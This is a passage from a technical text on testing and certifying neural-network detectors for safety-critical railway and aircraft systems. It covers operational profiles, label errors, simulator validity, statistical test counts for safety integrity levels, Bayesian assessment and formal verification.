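The program samples each property after the ones it depends on. It draws the type of line first, then the number of sections, then the length and curvature of each section given the type of line. This produces an abstract case, which the program makes concrete by drawing a number from each class. The class "fast", for example, covers speeds from 50 to 150 kilometres an hour, and the program might draw 87. A simulator can turn the completed description into images. The AI-LOK research project tried this in exploratory form and used the cases as prototypes for testing a railway object detector.

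The example shows that the calculation is feasible, but it does not supply a usable profile for a railway. Wiesbrock assumes equal probabilities for the number of track sections, the positions of signals and crossings, and the speeds of vehicles. He does not account for drivers slowing down near a crossing. The only moving objects in the model are a train and some cars, but the most important cases for an obstacle detector involve people. The method has yet to be tried in depth on a real AI system.

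Mistakes in the profile distort the estimated error rate. Suppose a detector misses 10% of obstacles in fog and 0.1% in clear weather. If the profile assumes that 1% of obstacles appear in fog, the estimated overall miss rate is 0.20%. If the true share is 2%, the actual miss rate is 0.30%, which is 50% higher. Engineers should therefore report the result for a range of plausible profiles.

### Linking the test data to the hazards

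A test set can match the profile perfectly and still contain no example of a rare danger. If a child runs onto the track once in 100,000 trips, a random sample of 10,000 trips will probably not include one. The technical report TR 5469 therefore ties the data to the hazard analysis with four questions. Here they are with examples from the aircraft braking system:

| Question about the test data | Example |
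|---|---|
| Is there data for every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis? | Images of No Entry signs, and of objects that resemble them |
| For each risk, does the data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it? | Low sun, rain, snow on the sign, signs on either side |
| For each of those situations, is there enough data, and is it diverse enough? | Low-sun images from many airports and evenings |
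| Are the results stable across inputs that a person would put in the same group? | The same sign slightly darker or a metre nearer |

For the second question, the report suggests combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of conditions instead of sampling them by how often they occur. Ten conditions with four values each have about a million complete combinations (4¹⁰) but only 720 pairs of values. Each test case covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen cases can cover every pair. TR 5469 recommends pairwise coverage of the important risk factors when safety requirements are moderately strict. For stricter requirements, engineers set their own coverage standard, which may include triples.

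Combinatorial testing can't produce an error rate because, as Wiesbrock objects, it ignores how often the combinations occur. A few dozen combinations may still reveal that the network fails whenever rain and low sun coincide, but engineers need the profile to work out how much that failure adds to the total error rate. TR 5469 calls for both methods at the middle level, where developers also estimate the probability of each condition and check that the data matches those estimates.

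To answer the fourth question, developers must also detect overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. One precaution is to keep the training and test data independent, if necessary by giving them to separate teams. For the braking system, all images from the same approach, or better still from the same airport, should go into the same set. Two images from the same approach are nearly identical, so splitting the images at random would not keep the sets independent.

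### Over-sampling rare and severe events

When an event is rare but very harmful, TR 5469 advises including it in the data in proportion to its risk (its probability times its severity). This gives engineers enough cases to study, but it also distorts the error rate, so they have to correct it with weights.

Suppose 99% of the obstacles on a line are branches and other debris, 1% are people, and hitting a person does 99 times as much harm as hitting debris. Both groups then carry the same risk (99 × 1 = 1 × 99), so a test set of 10,000 obstacles divided in proportion to risk contains 5,000 of each. Suppose the detector misses 5 pieces of debris and 100 people in this test set.

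| | Share in operation | Share in test set | Weight | Misses | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 5 | 9.9 |
| People | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 105 | 11.9 |

The raw miss rate is 105 in 10,000, or 1.05%. The weighted rate is 11.9 in 10,000, or about 0.12%, which is the rate to expect in operation. The general formula for n test cases is

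estimated miss rate = (1/n) · Σ weight of case i · error in case i,

where the error is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

A proportional sample of 10,000 would have contained only 100 people, with about two misses among them, so over-sampling gives a much more reliable estimate for the group that matters most. Because obstacles were sampled in proportion to risk, the raw 1.05% equals the miss rate weighted by harm. An engineer who compares it with a per-obstacle limit will reject detectors that meet the limit. Looking only at the 0.12%, however, may lead an engineer to overlook that the detector misses one person in 50. The record should include both the weighted total and the rate for each group.

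### Who decides the right answer

All these calculations assume that the test oracle is right. For images, labellers usually draw a box around each object and name it. TR 5469 gives an example of a labelling policy for road lanes: two people independently mark the boundaries in each image, and a third repeats the marking for a random 10% of the images.

The labels in widely used datasets are much less complete than a safety claim would need. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled four of these datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026). Several rounds of annotators marked every object they could find, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. Experts then checked a sample of images for objects missing from the labels. In Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the original labels lacked 11.1% of the visible objects, and the new ones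 still lacked 3.8%. In KITTI, another street dataset, the figures were 41.5% and 11.6%, although the count includes objects in regions that KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled.

Most of the missing objects were small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and that the annotators largely agreed on, the missing labels came to 3.6% of the original labels in Cityscapes and 2.4% in KITTI. Those rates are still far above the error rates in most safety targets.

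On KITTI, the new labels lowered the score of a detector trained on the original labels from 78.5 to 27.3, on a 100-point scale that combines missed and false detections. They raised the score of a general-purpose detector that had not been trained on KITTI from 29.2 to 39.4, putting it ahead. Part of that reversal reflects different rules about what to label, and on the other datasets the ranking of detectors stayed largely the same. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough for choosing the better of two detectors, but checking a safety target requires an accurate absolute score.

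### When the labels are worse than the network

Suppose a supplier claims an error rate of 0.1%, and 0.5% of the labels in the test set are wrong. In 10,000 cases, the network makes 10 mistakes and the labellers make 50. If the mistakes fall on different cases, the network disagrees with the labels 60 times, for a measured error rate of 0.6%. A perfect network would disagree 50 times, and one with twice the claimed error rate would disagree 70 times. Such counts vary by chance by about eight either way, so the three networks are hard to distinguish with this test.

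Subtracting the label errors would help only if engineers knew precisely how many there were. If they recheck 1,000 labels and find 5 wrong, the true rate of label errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. That range is ten times as wide as the network's error rate, which they want to measure.

A better remedy is to re-examine every disagreement. Reviewing sixty images takes little time, and it removes the 50 cases in which the network was right. It misses cases where the network and the label are wrong in the same way, because they produce no disagreement. A network trained on labels that omit people in dark clothing may overlook the same people, and the test will count each miss as correct.

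*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) addresses this problem in a text classifier whose training and test labels came from the same language model and so carried the same kind of error. A second model from a different family labelled all 1,065 test items and agreed with the original label on 96.5% of them. Disputed labels accounted for 11% of the classifier's mistakes. In the other 89%, both models agreed on the label and the classifier was wrong. In the example of the supplier's claim, by contrast, five out of six apparent mistakes come from the labels.

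Software can also search for label errors, but it misses many. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that even the best automatic methods missed up to 66% of the errors. Hasty relabelling may introduce more errors than it removes.

Showing annotators a suggested answer can bias them too. In the 2026 study, a suggestion raised the share of people choosing that answer by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, but had little or no effect on KITTI's street scenes. This bias is worth checking for when a network proposes the labels for its own test.

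### When experts disagree

Annotators sometimes disagree about a label because the question is vague. The KITTI driving dataset has separate classes for pedestrians, cyclists and people sitting down, so its annotators had to decide whether somebody was walking or sitting, although an automatic brake has to respond to all of them. The safety requirement should define the right answer, and labels made for another purpose may need converting to match it.

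Other disagreements remain even when the question is clear, because the object is distant, dark or half hidden. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes approaches to training that treat such disagreement as noise around a single true answer from those that preserve it as information. Penquitt and colleagues preserve it as a soft label, so if 8 of 11 people see a pedestrian, the label is 8/11.

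Whether a safety decision was correct depends on whether a person was on the track, but a soft label records only how well people could tell from the image. A later video frame or a second sensor may show whether someone was there. If neither does, engineers can calculate the miss rate both without the disputed images and with each one counted as a person. Suppose all annotators see a person in 900 images and disagree about another 100, and the network misses 1 of the clear cases and 40 of the disputed ones. Its miss rate is 0.11% without the disputed images and 4.1% with them. Discarding disputed images would make the test easier in the conditions where a detector is most likely to fail.

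### What simulated test data must show

A simulator avoids the labelling problem because the program that places a pedestrian in the scene already has the pedestrian's position. It can also produce scenes that are too dangerous or too rare to film. It remains an open question whether the network behaves the same way on simulated images as on real ones.

TR 5469 lists four properties to assess before relying on a simulator for approval:

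- Fitness for purpose: the simulator models whatever matters for this test. If the system never operates at night, nobody has to validate the camera model in low light.
- Capability: the simulated tests can reveal the faults in question, given the simulator's known simplifications.
- Correctness: the code and calculations are sound and do not produce unrealistic behaviour for untested inputs.
- Accuracy: the results match measurements from the real world, for the separate models of sensors, surroundings and vehicle and for the whole assembled from them.

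The report mentions, as possible evidence of realism, that human observers cannot distinguish the simulated images from real ones. This is weak evidence when the images are used to test a neural network, because the same report describes how changes too small for people to notice can completely alter a network's output. The network may therefore respond differently to two images that look the same to a person.

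Comparing the network's errors on matched scenes is more direct. Suppose engineers film 1,000 approaches to a sign and rebuild each one in the simulator. The network misses 5 signs in the real videos and 2 in the simulated ones, with only 1 miss common to both. The real miss rate is 2.5 times the simulated one. The small overlap is more worrying, because a correction factor can adjust the simulated miss rate but can't make the network fail in the right scenes. Even if the totals matched, engineers would still need to check whether the network had missed the same signs.

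Wiesbrock's railway project used rendered test cases, but he gives no figures comparing the detector's performance on them with its performance on a real line. Without that comparison, an error rate measured in a simulator can't be assumed to hold on a real railway. Real tests can cover far fewer situations than simulation, so TR 5469 uses them to check the simulator and to uncover hazards nobody had thought of.

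### Estimating performance situation by situation

Engineers can also keep a separate estimate for each kind of situation and combine the estimates last. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe a framework that does this. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and counts the network's successes and failures in each. If r is the number of successes in a situation and s the number of failures, then

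uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2),

expected success rate = r / (r + s + 2) + a · uncertainty,

where a is the success rate that engineers assume before seeing any data. With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate equals a. As data accumulates, the assumption fades. The framework then combines the situations according to how often each occurs and carries the uncertainty along.

Herd and colleagues first ran 5,000 simulated cycles in eight situations whose failure rates they had set themselves, and the estimates moved towards those rates. This checks the arithmetic but says little about real networks, because the simulated failures obeyed the framework's assumptions. They then tested a camera-based detector on 10,000 road images, which they sorted by weather and time of day. With a = 0.5, the results for detecting people included:

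| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The problem in fog barely affects the overall figure, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in fog at dawn or dusk. If those conditions accounted for 10% of an operator's encounters with people, the same detector would find about 61% of people overall.

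The foggy result leaves little doubt that the detector is worse in fog, though Herd and colleagues treat it mainly as a reason to collect more data or restrict use. If the cases were independent, a detector with a true success rate of 65% would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 such samples. More data would show how bad the detector is in fog.

Combining the results for each situation gave the same average as pooling all the images, 65.3%, but raised the standard deviation from about 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. Herd and colleagues call the pooled figure potentially overconfident. If the images were a random sample of real operation, however, the smaller standard deviation would be a fair estimate of the uncertainty in the overall rate. The averages agree because the profile used the dataset's own mix of weather. The main benefit of the framework is therefore the breakdown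 by situation, which shows where to gather more test data and lets engineers apply a different profile when conditions change after deployment.

The estimates are less reliable where data is scarce. Changing the prior assumption a from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the foggy estimate from 21.7% to 28.3% but barely changed the clear-day estimate. The data contained only one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. The framework estimated a 33% success rate for that situation, a figure that comes entirely from the prior assumption. When the situation is uncertain, the framework splits the evidence, so a failure in probable rain might count 0.8 towards rain and 0.2 towards dry weather. Outright misclassification of the situation distorts the estimates more. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as foggy, even small amounts of mislabelled data visibly raised the foggy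 estimate.

Within a situation, the framework treats every person as equally important, so missing a nearby pedestrian counts the same as missing a distant one. It also treats every detection as an independent trial, although failures may cluster among people in dark clothing. Defining situations more narrowly would separate these cases but require far more data. Ten conditions with four values each would create about a million situations for the 24,650 people in this test, leaving nearly all of them empty. Herd and colleagues suggest arranging situations in a hierarchy so that similar ones can share evidence, but leave this to future work.

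## Counting errors and how many tests are needed

Even if the test set matches the operational profile and every label is right, a network that passes all the tests may still exceed its permitted failure probability, because a poor network sometimes passes a short test by chance. Engineers therefore choose the number of tests so that a network at the limit would rarely pass them all.

### The zero-failure bound

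If a safety function fails on a random demand with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

A function with p = 0.01 passes 100 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence that p is below 1 in 100. The usual convention is to require enough tests that a function at the limit would pass them all at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

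n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p.

For p = 0.01 the formula gives 298.07, so engineers need 299 tests. If the function passes all 299, they can state with 95% confidence that p is below 0.01. The table applies the formula to the upper limit of each SIL band.

| Level | Failure probability must be below | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure allowed, 95% confidence |
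|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives rounded versions of the failure-free test counts. The counts in an annex to IEC 61508 are ten times as high because they are based on the lower end of each SIL's band of failure probabilities. For SIL 4, the lower end is 10⁻⁵ per demand, so the annex's table, reprinted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), requires 300,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence. Anyone who quotes a test count for a SIL should say which end of the band it refers to.

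The network is allotted only part of the safety function's allowed failure rate, so testing it takes more trials than testing the whole function. For example, showing that it meets Pai's limit of 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000 would take 14,978 independent approaches without a failure.

The last column uses the probability of at most one failure,

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Allowing one failure raises the number of tests needed by nearly 60%, from 299 to 473. Engineers have to choose between the two plans before they start. If they run 299 tests, see one failure and then extend the run to 473, a function with p = 0.01 has two chances to pass, and passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

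### When several tests fail

For k failures in n tests, the exact 95% upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability 5%:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0 to k.

A computer solves this for p. In 3,000 independent tests, the results are:

| Failures | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
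| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |

With two failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is three times the observed rate, and with five it is about twice. A supplier who reports only the observed rate leaves out this margin.

Machine learning papers often use Hoeffding's inequality instead. It limits the chance that a measured error rate differs from the true one by more than a tolerance ε:

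P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

If that chance must not exceed δ, the number of samples must be at least

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai uses this formula to size the test set for the aircraft braking network. He sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the highest tolerable rate of 0.124, and δ to 0.001. The formula gives ln(2,000) / 0.000288, or 26,393 samples.

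An exact binomial test would need about a quarter of that. With 6,500 independent images, a network with a true miss rate of 0.112 would have a chance of just under 1 in 1,000 of missing 650 (10%) or fewer. If Pai dropped his safety factor and tested directly against 0.124, about 1,750 images would be enough.

Hoeffding's inequality needs more samples because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution, including the most variable case, a network that is wrong half the time. Pai calls his figure a pessimistic worst case and mentions the normal approximation to the binomial as an alternative that needs fewer samples. The excess is tolerable at a miss rate of 10% but enormous for rare failures. Showing that p is below 0.0001 takes 29,956 tests without a failure by the exact method and about 150 million by the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality.

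### Passing good networks as well as rejecting bad ones

A test can accept a network that exceeds the limit or reject one that meets it. Statisticians call the probabilities of these two errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. The 5% in the calculations so far is the consumer's risk. A supplier can't tell from it how often a good network will fail the test.

Power analysis calculates the probability that a network of a given quality will pass a test. The table shows this probability for three tests against a limit of 0.001, each with a consumer's risk of about 5%.

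| Test | Passes if true rate is 0.001 | Passes if 0.0005 | Passes if 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 demands, no failures allowed | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 4,742 demands, one failure allowed | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 25,500 demands, 17 failures allowed | 5% | 90% | nearly always |

A network with half the permitted failure rate meets the requirement, yet it fails the shortest test nearly four times out of five. Giving it a 90% chance of passing takes 25,500 demands, more than eight times the minimum. Engineers can avoid most of the extra testing if they can build a network with a tenth of the permitted failure rate.

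Choosing test cases carefully can also reduce the effort of operational testing. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points to two sampling methods that do this using information about the network.

### Failures per hour

A function with a constant failure rate of λ per hour runs for t hours without failing with probability

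P(no failure in t hours) = exp(−λt).

If failures occur at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ per hour takes t = 3.0 / λ hours of operation without a failure. For the upper limit of SIL 1, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, this is about 300,000 hours, or 34 years for a single system. For the upper limit of SIL 4, it is 300 million hours. Showing that a system meets the aviation requirement for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours, takes about 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 34 years for 10,000 systems running in parallel.

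*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates required of such software. Its example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure.

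Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell to 0.0008 after six fixes. If the trend continued and the program processed ten inputs a second, it would reach the required level after 23 fixes. But each bug is rarer than the one before, so finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

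The other shortcut is to let several separately written programs vote. The calculated failure rate is tiny if the programs fail independently, but confirming that they are independent enough to reach that rate takes as much testing as confirming the rate directly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, then after t₀ failure-free hours

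P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure. An observer who gives a program an even chance of lasting a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have believed it would last that long before the test began.

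A good track record doesn't justify such a belief either. By their formula, if a company's last n products all met an extreme target, the next one has a chance of (n + 1) / (n + 2) of meeting it too, which is 90% after eight products.

### How far the 1993 limits apply

Both arguments concern extreme targets. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to find a failure at their target drops from over a million years to 1.3 years. They see little use for this in real-time control, but it suits many protective functions.

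A network that handles 100 images a second can process the 29,956 test cases for SIL 4 in five minutes, but assembling those cases is much harder. If a machine needs its safety function twice a year, a single site would take about 15,000 years to record that many real demands, so engineers have to stage or simulate nearly all of them.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the fixed limits of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand that later authors attributed to them. What testing can show depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubt shifted to the test equipment and the oracle. For example, if an oracle recognises only half of all failures, 2,995 tests with no detected failures support an upper bound of 0.002 on the failure probability, rather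 than 0.001.

In the mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?*, Bishop (2020) replied to sceptics that the UK nuclear industry applies statistical testing to safety-critical systems. According to the message he was answering, it takes about 200 days of testing to demonstrate a modest target of no more than one failure in 1,000 hours at 99% confidence.

Daniels and Tudor object to the method itself, because it assumes the same chance of success on every run. They imagine a program that passes 65,535 tests and then fails on the next run because a counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February, so it can run correctly for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 and then fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin's reply, *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022), points out that such examples violate the conditions of the statistical model.

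Ladkin set out those conditions in 2015. The inputs in the test must have the same distribution as those in future use, the software must start each run in a known state, and testers must detect every failure. They must also rule out hidden influences on the software. In one assessment he describes, a developer was sure that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

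A frozen network that processes one image at a time has no counter to overflow, although the tracking software around it may have one. The leap-day example is more relevant, because a network tested on camera images from April to October can build up a long error-free record and then fail in the first snow. Ladkin's reply is mathematically correct, but engineers must still prove that their test meets the conditions, which is the main difficulty for a camera working outdoors.

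### Adding what the assessor already knows

A confidence bound describes how reliable the test procedure is, not the probability that a particular network is good. Suppose suppliers submit 100 networks, of which 90 have an error rate exactly at the allowed limit and 10 are nearly perfect. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence passes, on average, about 4.5 of the 90 and all 10 good ones. Nearly a third of the networks that pass are therefore inadequate, even though the test worked as designed.

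To calculate the chance that a given network is good, an assessor needs a prior, which is a probability distribution expressing beliefs about p before the test. The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to update the prior with the test results. Few assessors could defend a complete distribution, but default choices add their own assumptions. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that default priors can introduce dangerous optimism. One common default, the Jeffreys prior, would cut the number of clean tests needed for SIL 3 from 2,995 to about 1,920 with no new evidence about the network.

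Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. According to Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states one or more partial beliefs, such as:

- an upper limit on the average value of p,
- a probability that p is below some small value,
- a probability that p is exactly zero,
- a minimum probability of passing a given number of tests.

Many complete priors are consistent with these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the test, and the assessor claims nothing stronger than that conclusion.

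Take an assessor who is 90% sure that p is at most 0.0001 and wants to be 95% sure that it is at most 0.001. To find the worst prior, look at where the two portions of belief could lie. The favourable 90% can sit anywhere from 0 to 0.0001. It does least for the claim at 0.0001, where a network is most likely to fail a test and lose credit. The remaining 10% does most damage just above 0.001, where the claim is false but the network still has the best chance of passing. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence is therefore at least

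0.9 · 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 · 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 · 0.999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% at n = 830, compared with 2,995 tests without a prior. The saving depends heavily on the first number the assessor states:

| Prior confidence that p ≤ 0.0001 | Clean tests for 95% confidence that p ≤ 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no tests, but one who starts with 50% needs more than the classical method does, because the worst prior puts the remaining 50% of the probability just above the limit. In the 90% case, the tests only improve the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, and a network exactly at the limit would have a 44% chance of passing all 830. If the evidence justified a starting confidence of only 70%, the same tests would support 83% confidence.

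A sceptical certifier should therefore focus on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues propose to derive it from work done during development, such as formal checks of how the network responds to small input changes and theoretical bounds on its error. They list several steps in this argument as open problems.

Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that, even for conventional software, users of IEC 61508 could not agree on what reliability follows from its recommended practices. A belief that p is exactly zero is especially hard to defend for a network, because no classifier can always be right about images that people label differently. The certifier should also check that the developers haven't used the same test results both to form the prior and to update it.

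An operator may care less about whether p is below 0.001 than about whether the next 1,000 demands will pass without a failure. Salako (2025) derives worst-case values for this kind of prediction in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

The worst-case prior depends on the quantity being estimated. Suppose the same assessor, who is 90% sure that the failure probability is no higher than 0.0001, sees 3,000 tests without a failure and wants to know the chance that the network will also survive the next 1,000 demands. That chance is lowest, at about 89%, when the remaining 10% of the prior is placed on a failure probability of about 0.0004. A much worse network would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably survive the next 1,000 demands. The formula for an observer without prior knowledge gives a 75% chance.

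### Tests that are not independent

All of these counts assume independent tests, which successive images from one approach are not. Survey statisticians convert such samples into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ),

where m is the number of images per group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (always the same).

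If Pai's 26,393 images came from approaches of twelve images each and ρ were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 4,060 independent images. That is too few even for the exact test, which needs about 6,500. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to about 2,200, one per approach.

Clustered failures also weaken the evidence from a clean record. If failures come in runs of ten on average, a function with p = 0.001 starts a run only about once in 10,000 demands. Testers would then need about 29,900 clean demands in sequence, ten times the usual number, to support the SIL 3 limit. Counting each whole approach as one test keeps the formulas valid but greatly reduces the number of tests.

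In 2020, Zhao and colleagues reported a belief among specialists that dependence between tests matters little when failures are rare or absent. They called for further study, preferably with conservative methods. The belief is reasonable for a reactor protection system that returns to the same initial state after every demand, but it does not hold for successive video frames.

Two papers have since extended conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives bounds that do not require independence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also covers tests with failures, and its worst-case priors depend on whether the failures occurred in succession or separately, which a simple count of failures would not show. These methods replace the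 assumption of independence with a stated degree of doubt about it, so the certifier has one more belief to examine.

### Reusing the test set

Developers rarely train just one network. Suppose they train 20 versions, all with a true failure probability exactly at the limit, and test each on the same 2,995 cases. Each version has a 5% chance of passing with no failures. If the versions fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The developers can then submit a version that passed only by chance.

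If they fix the number of versions in advance, they can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 20. Each version then must pass 5,989 tests, twice as many as before. The correction works no matter how the versions' errors overlap. In Hoeffding's formula, the same correction raises Pai's sample from 26,393 to 36,794.

No such simple correction exists once developers look at the failures and adjust the network in response. They may then be tuning it to the images in the test set, so good results on those images are weak evidence of how it performs on others. The usual safeguard is to keep the test set from the developers and use it only once, on the final version. For a SIL 4 limit, that means setting aside about 30,000 independent hazard situations.

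### Retraining after a failure

When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer can often find the faulty line and change it. Wiesbrock notes that this is impossible for a network, because nobody knows what its individual parameters mean. Developers usually add examples similar to the failed test to the training data and train the network again. Retraining can change the network's answers to any input, including those it used to get right.

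After a network is changed, its earlier passes are results for a different network. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that even in conventional software a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can rule this out. Daniels and Tudor likewise conclude that after any change the count starts again unless engineers can justify keeping the old results. They add that a program that ran for 10,000 hours with ten failures, all since fixed, deserves less confidence than one that ran for 10,000 hours with none.

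The new count also requires new test cases, because the old ones have now influenced training. A network with an error rate of half the SIL 3 limit passes the shortest test only 22% of the time, so its developer can expect to use up several sets of 2,995 cases.

Testing each retrained version on new cases doesn't remove the effect of repeated attempts. If every version's error rate is exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and after 14 attempts the developer is more likely than not to have a certificate. A certifier therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

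Developers can avoid retraining by leaving the network unchanged after a failure, if they planned the test to allow for failures. For a limit of 0.001, they would complete all 4,742 demands with the same network and accept it if it failed only once. They would then deploy a network that they know gives the wrong answer in at least one situation.

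## Analysing the network to bound its error rate

Engineers test a network by running it on sample cases and counting the wrong answers, without using its parameters. But they know the value of every parameter, and one calculation on those values can cover infinitely many inputs. If the calculation proves that the network is right throughout some part of the input space, engineers do not need to test samples from that part.

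### Proving a property over a region

Formal verification of a network starts from a region of inputs and a property that the output must have throughout that region. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call these the precondition and the postcondition. A solver then looks for a proof that every input in the region gives an output with the property. It may instead find a counterexample, an input in the region whose output lacks the property, or run out of time. A solver is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if it always reaches a correct verdict given enough time.

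A network with two neurons is enough to show the calculation. Suppose a machine has to stop when a person comes too near. The input x is the person's closeness, from 0 at the edge of the sensor's range to 1 at the machine. The network computes

a = max(0, 2x)

b = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = a − b − 0.5

and stops the machine if y is above 0. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here y climbs from −0.5 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then stays level, so the machine stops whenever x is above 0.25.

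If the safety requirement is to stop for every x from 0.2 to 1, a solver would return a counterexample such as x = 0.22, where y = 0.44 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.06 and the machine keeps running. The designers would then know that a missed hazard exists, but not how often it will occur.

### Why a true property can go unproved

For x from 0.4 to 1, the network meets the requirement, since y never falls below 0.3. The way to look for a proof that takes the least computation is to pass the whole range through the network one step at a time. With x between 0.4 and 1, a lies between 0.8 and 2, and b between 0 and 1. These ranges allow y to be as low as 0.8 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.7 and as high as 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. Because the lower bound is negative, this method fails to prove that the network meets the requirement.

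The bound is loose because it combines the smallest a, which occurs at x = 0.4, with the largest b, which occurs at x = 1. No single input produces both. Splitting the region reduces this error:

| Range of x | a | b | Bounds on y | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1.6 to 2 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 |

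All three lower bounds are positive, so the three pieces together prove the property.

A better method keeps track of how a and b depend on x. In this region a is exactly 2x. The curve for b has a kink at x = 0.5, but it never rises above the straight line (2x − 0.8) / 1.2 that joins its two ends. Therefore

y ≥ 2x − (2x − 0.8) / 1.2 − 0.5 = x/3 + 1/6,

which is at least 0.3 for every x from 0.4 up. This proves the property in one pass, and here the bound happens to be exact.

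In a larger network the errors from these straight lines build up from layer to layer, so the leading tools bound with lines and split into cases wherever the bound is too loose. Verification takes a lot of computation because of this splitting. A neuron whose input can be either positive or negative within the region creates two cases, so 300 such neurons can create up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases.

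### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

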